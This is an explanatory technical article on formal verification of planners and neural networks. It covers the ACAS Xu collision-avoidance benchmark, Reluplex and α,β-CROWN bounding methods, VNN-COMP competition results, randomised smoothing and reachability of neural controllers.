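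Even a perfect search of the domain model will miss errors in a planner that does not follow it. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes this problem in MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. Maintenance sessions had to be two to five orbits apart, but the developers had built this rule into the search program instead of the domain model. When the team ran a model checker on finished plans, they found that a bug in the program's optimiser was producing plans that broke the rule.

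The domain model may also describe the world incorrectly. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) addresses the case where the planner starts without the true preconditions and effects of its actions. The aim is to learn a model cautious enough that every plan made with it also works in the real domain.

Engineers sometimes rewrite a domain model to make planning faster. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) presents a tool that can prove that two models solve the same problems, whatever objects the problems contain. The tool proved this for every pair of equivalent models it was tested on, in under 43 seconds each. However, the two models may solve a problem with different actions, so a proof that all plans from one are safe does not automatically apply to the other.

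Language models can now also write planning models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that their output usually has valid syntax, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. The benchmark dates from 2024, and current language models may do better. Other systems have a language model write the plan itself. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes one that checks such a plan against the user's rules with a model checker. This can catch a bad plan before anyone carries it out, but each check covers only one plan.

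NASA still relies mostly on testing for its onboard planners. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) says that one of these planners has scheduled the Perseverance rover's activities since October 2023, and that by December 2025 it had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 Martian days. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that engineers tested the planner's first release against 154 requirements, partly by adapting plans the rover had already carried out. In the 2022 paper, Chien gives several reasons why space missions have made limited use of formal methods. Engineers have to write formal specifications, which may contain mistakes, models of spacecraft have to combine time, resources and geometry, and a complete search is often computationally infeasible.

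## ACAS Xu: proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

The domain models for the Remote Agent and Earth Observer 1 consisted of rules that engineers had written and could read one by one. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on thousands of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell what the network will do by reading them. But a trained network is an exact mathematical function, so a verifier can work on the network itself rather than a hand-made model of it. Researchers first did this at a useful scale with a set of small networks for keeping aircraft apart.

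The networks belong to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system compares its own aircraft, the "ownship", with a nearby "intruder" and issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

### From one table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers used an optimisation method to calculate a score for every advisory in millions of possible encounters. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A reduced version, with 120 million states and five scores for each, still needed more than 2 gigabytes. That was too much for existing certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.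 Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network of only 2.4 megabytes to reproduce the scores.

One large network was slow to run, so the developers replaced it with 45 small ones. There is one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
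- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, in radians (0 is straight ahead)
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians (0 is the same heading, and π or −π is the opposite one)
- v_own and v_int, the two aircraft's speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are the scores of the five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Six layers of 50 ReLUs each lie between the inputs and outputs. Each ReLU multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise.

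A computer could check the table's 120 million states one at a time, as in the lift example. The networks also accept every value between those states, so no list of test inputs can cover them all.

### Two properties as inequalities

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for these networks, which have since become a standard benchmark. Two of them are:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 |
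|---|---|---|
| In words | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" has a good score | If the intruder is close ahead and flying towards the ownship, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" |
| ρ | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ | any | at least 3.10 |
| v_own | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| v_int | at most 60 | at least 960 |
| Required output | score of "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500 | score of "clear of conflict" > lowest of the other four |

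Both properties have the same form, with a region X of inputs to the network f and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The verifier must determine whether any x in X gives an f(x) in Y. For property 3, Y contains all outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. An input in X whose output is in Y is a counterexample, and a single forward pass confirms it. If no counterexample exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X.

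### Why ReLUs make the question hard

Without ReLUs, every output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The verifier would then only have to check whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which computers can do quickly even for thousands of variables.

A ReLU is either active, when it passes its input on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once we fix which case each ReLU is in, the network is linear. But the number of linear problems to check doubles with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, which is another form of the state explosion problem.

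Many of these combinations are impossible, so a good method can skip them. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for every instance would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

Their proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find truth values that make every clause true. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, it computes

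1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The inner bracket counts how many of the three parts are true. If none is, the ReLU outputs 1 and the result is 0; otherwise, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network then adds the results of all n clauses. The sum can reach n only if some choice of truth values satisfies the whole formula, so anyone who can determine whether the output can equal n can solve 3-SAT.

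The inputs must also be kept from taking values such as 0.5. One way is to add the output x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x and require it to be zero. It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. (The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this step is also zero in the middle of the range, so the proof needs a repair of this kind.)

### Interval arithmetic and case splitting

A very small network shows how a verifier can avoid most of the cases. Let x be between −1 and 1, and let

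y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a y between 0 and 2. This is sound, because y never leaves that range, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.5. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, even though y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

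Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y ≤ 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 1.

These two cases cover every x, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. Two ReLUs could have required four cases, but fixing the first also fixed the second. Verifiers for larger networks depend on the same effect. They use a method called branch and bound, in which they calculate ranges, split where the ranges are too wide to settle the question, and calculate tighter ranges in each part.

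### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. The simplex method starts with a value for every variable, finds a value that breaks a constraint, and changes it. If this breaks another constraint, it repairs that one next. It continues until every constraint holds or until it finds a constraint that no change can repair, which shows that the problem has no solution.

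Katz and colleagues give each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. Their algorithm initially allows the output variable to differ from what the ReLU would compute for that input. It fixes any violated linear constraints, then looks for a ReLU whose two variables are inconsistent and changes one of them.

Their paper's example uses the network above, with x between 0 and 1, and they ask whether y can be between 0.5 and 1. The first ReLU has input a and output A, and the second has input b and output B. The constraints are a = x, b = −x, A = ReLU(a), B = ReLU(b) and y = A + B.

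| Step | x | a | A | b | B | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y and A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A is not ReLU(a) |
| Raise a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b is not −x |
| Lower b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The algorithm has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting. If we instead ask for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5, the repairs repeat without finding a solution. Reluplex then has to split on a ReLU, and both cases end in a contradiction because y is at most 1.

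In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let Reluplex repair a ReLU five times before splitting on it. The program also tightened each variable's range as it ran. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the ranges often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

### The results in 2017

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. None of the others answered more than three within four hours. They then tried Reluplex on the ten properties:

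| Property | Claim | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead and flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | proved on 42 | 3 |
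| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated on 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | proved on 1 | 28 |
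| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved on 1 | 6 |

Property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a tiny fraction of 2^300.

Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The specification was too strict in ruling this out. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output for that input differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

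The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but its implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed. The program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if necessary. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### The same benchmark in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its ACAS Xu benchmark tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on one network, for a total of 186 questions. Each tool has 116 seconds per question. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186, finding that the property held in 139 and was violated in 47. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural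 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools also settled all 186 the next year, with the same totals. One of these three was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The tools have become far faster, mostly through better ways of bounding a network's outputs. One of the three, PyRAT, proved property 1 on every network in under three seconds each, while Reluplex had needed 110 hours for 41 of them. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false. All three tools found a counterexample in under two seconds. In it, the network selects a strong turn even though the aircraft have ample vertical separation.

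Most of the 47 violations are less worrying than this one. Thirty-nine are violations of property 2. Another six come from applying properties 3 and 4 to three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks handle encounters in which the aircraft are at least a minute from losing vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" can be the right answer. The remaining two are violations of properties 7 and 8.

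The speeds may make the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the tools ran on newer hardware and the benchmark has used the same networks for years. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that developers carefully adapt their tools to the competition's benchmarks.

The newer results also contradict Reluplex on one network. Reluplex reported that property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but in 2026 several tools proved that it holds on two of those 36. Rounding or a small change in how the property was written could explain the difference.

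Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but an answer of "proved" is reliable only if the verifier has no bugs. One of the competition's benchmarks tests for such bugs with 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known in advance. In 2026 four tools got all 100 right, while three others lost points for wrong or unsupported answers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to supply a checkable proof, much like Wang and Abdulaziz's certificates for planning problems.

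### What the proofs cover

Each proof covers an input region that a person specified, and some of these regions are very small. Property 7 allows every direction and heading and a wide range of distances and speeds. If we treat its region as the network's full input range, property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of that volume, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. A small region may still matter most, but the proof doesn't establish how the network behaves outside it.

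A network can therefore satisfy most of the ten properties and still differ from the table in many states. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, which they describe as the logic used in operation. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for turns with their single network. The two teams' tables differ in size, so different versions may explain part of the gap. A mismatch is not always a fault, since Julian and colleagues' network did better than the table on most measures in simulated encounters.

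Boniol and colleagues propose avoiding the approximation by storing the table as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the input that keeps one copy of each repeated part. The diagram gives the same advisory as the table in every state, and a computer can check its properties exactly. However, it records only the winning advisory, not the scores.

ACAS Xu uses those scores to deal with imprecise sensors. It considers several states the encounter might be in, weights each state's scores by how likely the state is, and adds them up. A property proved for the network at every single state can fail after this step. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the lowest score wins:

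| | Clear of conflict | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| State 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The network selects a turn in both states, as property 3 requires, but the whole system would output "clear of conflict". Property 1 does not have this problem, because an average of scores that are all at most 1,500 is also at most 1,500.

Each proof also covers only one decision. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even if the ownship immediately turns hard, it moves only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends mainly on earlier advisories, and therefore on how the networks and the aircraft's motion affect each other over the whole encounter.

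## Image classifiers: bounding the outputs of larger networks

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs with physical meanings, so an engineer can write down the region where a property should hold. An image classifier takes thousands of numbers, and nobody can write inequalities that pick out all the images of a cat. Researchers therefore mostly verify a narrower property called local robustness. Image classifiers are also much larger, with up to millions of ReLUs instead of 300. To handle them, verifiers mainly calculate tighter bounds, which leave fewer cases to split.

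### Local robustness

A classifier calculates a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. It is locally robust at an image x₀, for a distance ε, if every image within ε of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. The distance between two images is usually the largest difference in any one pixel value. The set of images within ε of x₀ is called an ε-ball, although with this distance it has the shape of a box.

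Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If ε is 2/255, each value can move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Counting only whole steps, the ball can contain 5^3,072 images, or about 10^2,147, all of which look the same to a person.

To prove robustness, a verifier computes an upper bound, over the whole ball, on each wrong label's score minus the original label's score. If the bound is negative for every wrong label, the original label scores highest at every point in the ball, and the proof succeeds.

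Such a proof covers every one of the infinitely many inputs in a region around one sampled image, but it does not cover a photograph of the same cat from another angle. Researchers attempt the proof for many test images and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. Correct labels are required because a network that gives every image the same label is robust on all of them. Certified accuracy is still an average over a sample of images, even though each proof is exhaustive within its region.

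### Straight-line bounds for a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero or u is at most zero, the ReLU stays active or inactive throughout and is therefore linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier can enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards at zero, so it never rises above this line. The lower line never rises above the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

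Consider a small network with one input x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5)

Its output rises from 0 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The true maximum is therefore 0.5. To bound f from above, a verifier needs an upper line for the first ReLU and a lower line for the second, which f subtracts. The first ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. The second one's lower line is α(x − 0.5). Together they give

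f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its largest value is at one end of the range:

| Slope α | Value at x = −1 | Value at x = 1 | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In general, the two ends are 3α and 1 − α. Raising α increases the first and decreases the second, so the bound is best when they are equal, at α = 1/4.

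That proves f ≤ 0.8, for example, but not f ≤ 0.6. For the second claim the verifier can split the range at x = 0.5, where the second ReLU switches on:

- If x is between −1 and 0.5, the second ReLU outputs 0. The first one's input now lies between −1 and 0.5, so its upper line is (x + 1)/3, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is between 0.5 and 1, both ReLUs are active and f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

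One split has given the true maximum.

### From CROWN to α,β-CROWN

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, applies these lines to a whole network. It starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight by its upper line and each one that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of the ReLUs one layer earlier, and the method repeats the step until only pixel values remain:

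output ≤ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The largest value of this sum in the ball is its value at x₀ plus ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), because each pixel value can move by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. CROWN gets l and u for each ReLU by running the same calculation from that ReLU back to the pixels. Many ReLUs depend on the same pixels, so their effects can partly cancel, which this calculation takes into account and interval arithmetic does not.

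A later version, α-CROWN, also searches for good slopes by adjusting them all in small steps, in the direction that tightens the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can make the result less precise but not unsound.

If the bound is still positive, the verifier uses branch and bound, splitting on a ReLU that could be active or inactive. In the small example, this narrowed the range of x. In an image classifier, each ReLU's input z depends on many pixels, so a split cuts the ball at an angle and the result is no longer a box. β-CROWN handles this by adding a term to the bound. For the case where z is at most zero, for example, it adds −βz, with β at least zero. This term is never negative for images in that case, so the bound still holds for them. For images outside the case, the term is zero or negative, so they raise the bound less. The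 verifier tunes β together with the slopes.

The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs these calculations on graphics processors. In 2025, its developers added a step that uses each split to narrow the ranges of other ReLUs; their account appears in Kaulen and colleagues' paper. The small example shows why this helps. If the verifier had kept the first ReLU's old upper line, (x + 1)/2, after the split, both halves would still have had a bound of 0.75. On one set of control problems, the new step can cut the running time by more than half.

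Splitting matters much more for proofs than for counterexamples. In 2026 Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, in the annual competition VNN-COMP. It searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN with optimised slopes, but it never splits. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

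### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout scored zero. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, for a maximum of 1,600 on the regular benchmarks.

The organisers also counted mistakes under two rules. The exact rule, which decided the ranking, accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran the network on it. The tolerant rule also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to 10^-6.

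| Tool | Score | Questions settled | Wrong answers, exact rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of the 2,699 regular questions. But 1,080 of those concerned very small sentence classifiers, and the share varied a lot between kinds of network:

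| Benchmark | Kind of network | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CORA | fully connected | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
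| Vision transformer | transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| cGAN | image generator and checker | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. A residual network is a convolutional one in which some layers add their input to their output.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 questions, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel. The share of questions a verifier settles also depends on how the benchmarks' designers chose the images. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed images that CROWN-style bounds could verify without splitting, so a verifier would settle a larger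 share of an unfiltered test set.

Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder for these methods to verify. They multiply calculated values by one another and apply exponential functions, so fixing a few on-or-off choices does not make them linear. The benchmark's two transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their designers simplified them to make verification easier. Proofs covering all of a transformer's possible inputs exist only for even simpler tasks.

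The July 2026 competition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions. Vibecheck, the tool built with Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, the share of questions α,β-CROWN settled rose to 80%, although the images may differ between the two years.

Kaulen also measured certified accuracy on 10,000 test images for each of six networks. He had trained them with a method that rewards tight bounds as well as correct labels, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the results were:

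| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary residual networks, which aren't trained for provable robustness, label about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so provable robustness currently means a large loss of accuracy. Timeouts also make the two networks for ε = 2/255 hard to compare. The standard one has the higher certified accuracy, but if every image that timed out were robust, the wide one would have the higher figure, at 74.6% to 72.6%.

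### Verifying a network in parts

Large networks can also exhaust a verifier's memory. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a system that divides the work into smaller problems. The general idea is to cut a network in two, prove that the first part's outputs always lie in some set S, and then prove that the second part gives an acceptable result for every input in S. Together, the two proofs cover the whole network.

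Whether this works depends on the choice of S. In the small network above, f = A − 2B, where A is the output of the first ReLU and B is the output of the second. If S only limits A to between 0 and 1 and B to between 0 and 0.5, the second proof can show only that f ≤ 1. If the first proof also shows that A − B ≤ 0.5, then f = (A − B) − B ≤ 0.5, which is the true maximum.

CoVeNN refines such sets step by step and can use different verifiers for the individual problems. On 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many properties as the best existing verifiers. Those verifiers can therefore have verified about 20 at most, so most of the test problems were probably too large for them.

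### Wrong answers and rounding errors

The tools' mistakes have several causes. SobolBox, for example, reports that a property holds without trying to prove it. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and gives this answer if it finds no violation. It gave this answer to about 800 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier questions, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the 1,080. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers marked 403 of SobolBox's answers on this benchmark as wrong.

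Tools that do attempt proofs also make mistakes. The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of 50 properties, each with a hidden counterexample that standard searches often miss. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT declared 12 of the properties proved and CORA 18. The exact rule counted these 30 answers as correct, and the tolerant rule counted them as wrong. The developers of the verifier Marabou acknowledge a similar problem with vision transformers in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Marabou passed part of the work to a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed when there was one.

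Some disagreements come from rounding. Verifiers mostly reason about a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers usually run it with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

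An attacker can search for such cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard constructed images that changed a network's label even though a complete verifier had certified the network as robust for those images.

Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the network's own. A verifier can protect its bounds by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT can do this when it runs on an ordinary processor. To allow for rounding in the deployed network, a verifier can check that the right label's score exceeds the wrong one's by a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 3,072 products can be off by about 0.02% of their combined size, and such errors can grow from layer to layer. The margin has to allow for this worst case, though typical errors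 are much smaller.

A property that holds exactly can fail if a tolerance loosens the limits even slightly. In 2026 the competition's organisers therefore required each counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region and ran every network with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed the limits by up to 10^-4 still earned full points, but it could not be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so borderline answers may still differ from the exact mathematics.

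A verifier can also write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. This guards against bugs as well as rounding errors in the verifier, but the proofs can be long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) made them 37% to 82% smaller by removing unnecessary steps. Checking took 30% to 88% less time, while verification took 7% to 20% longer. A checked proof about the network's formula still needs a margin for rounding before it applies to the network as it runs.

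### Whether an ε-ball is the right set of images

People want a classifier to recognise a stop sign in rain, at dusk or from the side, but the ε-ball around a test image contains almost none of those views. With ε = 2/255, even brightening the whole picture by 1% of the full scale takes it outside the ball. A network could therefore be robust within the ε-ball around every test image and still fail when the lighting changes.

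Verifying ε-balls is still useful, partly because attackers can make these small changes. A classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise is unreliable whatever else it can do, so local robustness is a reasonable minimum requirement. It is also easy to specify, because it doesn't require defining what a stop sign looks like.

Verifiers can handle more realistic changes if someone can describe them mathematically. In one competition benchmark, a second network takes a handwritten digit and a few control values and produces a slanted version of the digit, which goes to a classifier. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks every setting of the controls within a given range. In 2025, three tools settled all 72 questions, finding that the property held in 65. These proofs depend on the second network producing realistic slants, much as a proof about a plan depends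 on the domain model.

Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers small movements of a camera indoors. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional scan to work out how far each pixel value can change during a movement, and the verifier checks every combination of values in those ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 questions, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

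The sentence-classifier benchmark shows how hard it is to choose a good region to verify for language. One of its networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the network then classifies. The benchmark takes generated rewordings of a sentence and uses the smallest box that contains all their lists as the region to verify. A proof covers every point in the box, but many of those points may correspond to no sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the lists.

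### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for classifiers of any size, but its guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and runs the original classifier on the noisy image. The smoothed classifier outputs the label that is most likely under this noise. Let p be that label's probability at an image x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud of noisy images moves too, but it still overlaps the old cloud. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Cohen and colleagues showed that the label's new probability is at least

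Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The worst case occurs when a flat boundary separates the label from the others and the attacker moves straight towards it. The label keeps a probability above one half, and so remains the most likely, as long as

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

If p is 0.9, for example, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a distance of 1.28σ.

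Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule puts p above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 2.7σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows only to about 4.0σ. The tester generates the noise, so the samples have exactly the distribution that the theorem requires, whereas ordinary tests may not resemble the conditions in which people use a system.

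At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in 20 could be false. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence and 100,000 noisy copies per image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This radius allows a large change to a few pixels. But an ImageNet input typically has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by one step of 1/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, which is outside the radius.

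The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so users have to deploy that version and run many forward passes for each prediction. These predictions also rely on samples, so the deployed program has a small chance of returning a different label from the one in the certificate. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but hides detail that the classifier needs to recognise the image.

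## Neural controllers in a feedback loop: computing every reachable state

The ACAS Xu properties described earlier each concern one decision. In flight, each decision changes the aircraft's position, and the new position becomes part of the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. A controller in a closed loop can lead a system into danger even if every decision meets its specification.

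Take a system whose state is one number, x, which the controller should keep near zero. At each step the controller outputs a number u, and the state becomes x' = x + u. A reasonable one-step property is that the controller always pushes the state towards zero, meaning that u has the opposite sign to x whenever x is not zero. The rule u = −2.5x has this property, but it pushes too hard, because x' = x − 2.5x = −1.5x. If the state starts at 1, it moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and its distance from zero keeps growing without limit. To catch this fault, a verifier has to examine the controller together with the system's dynamics, the rule by which its state changes.

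### Forward reachability

The search of the lift listed its reachable states one by one. A physical system has infinitely many, so a verifier handles them in sets. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a method that works forward from the start:

1. Take the set of possible starting states.
2. Bound the controller's outputs over this set, for example with the linear bounds used for image classifiers.
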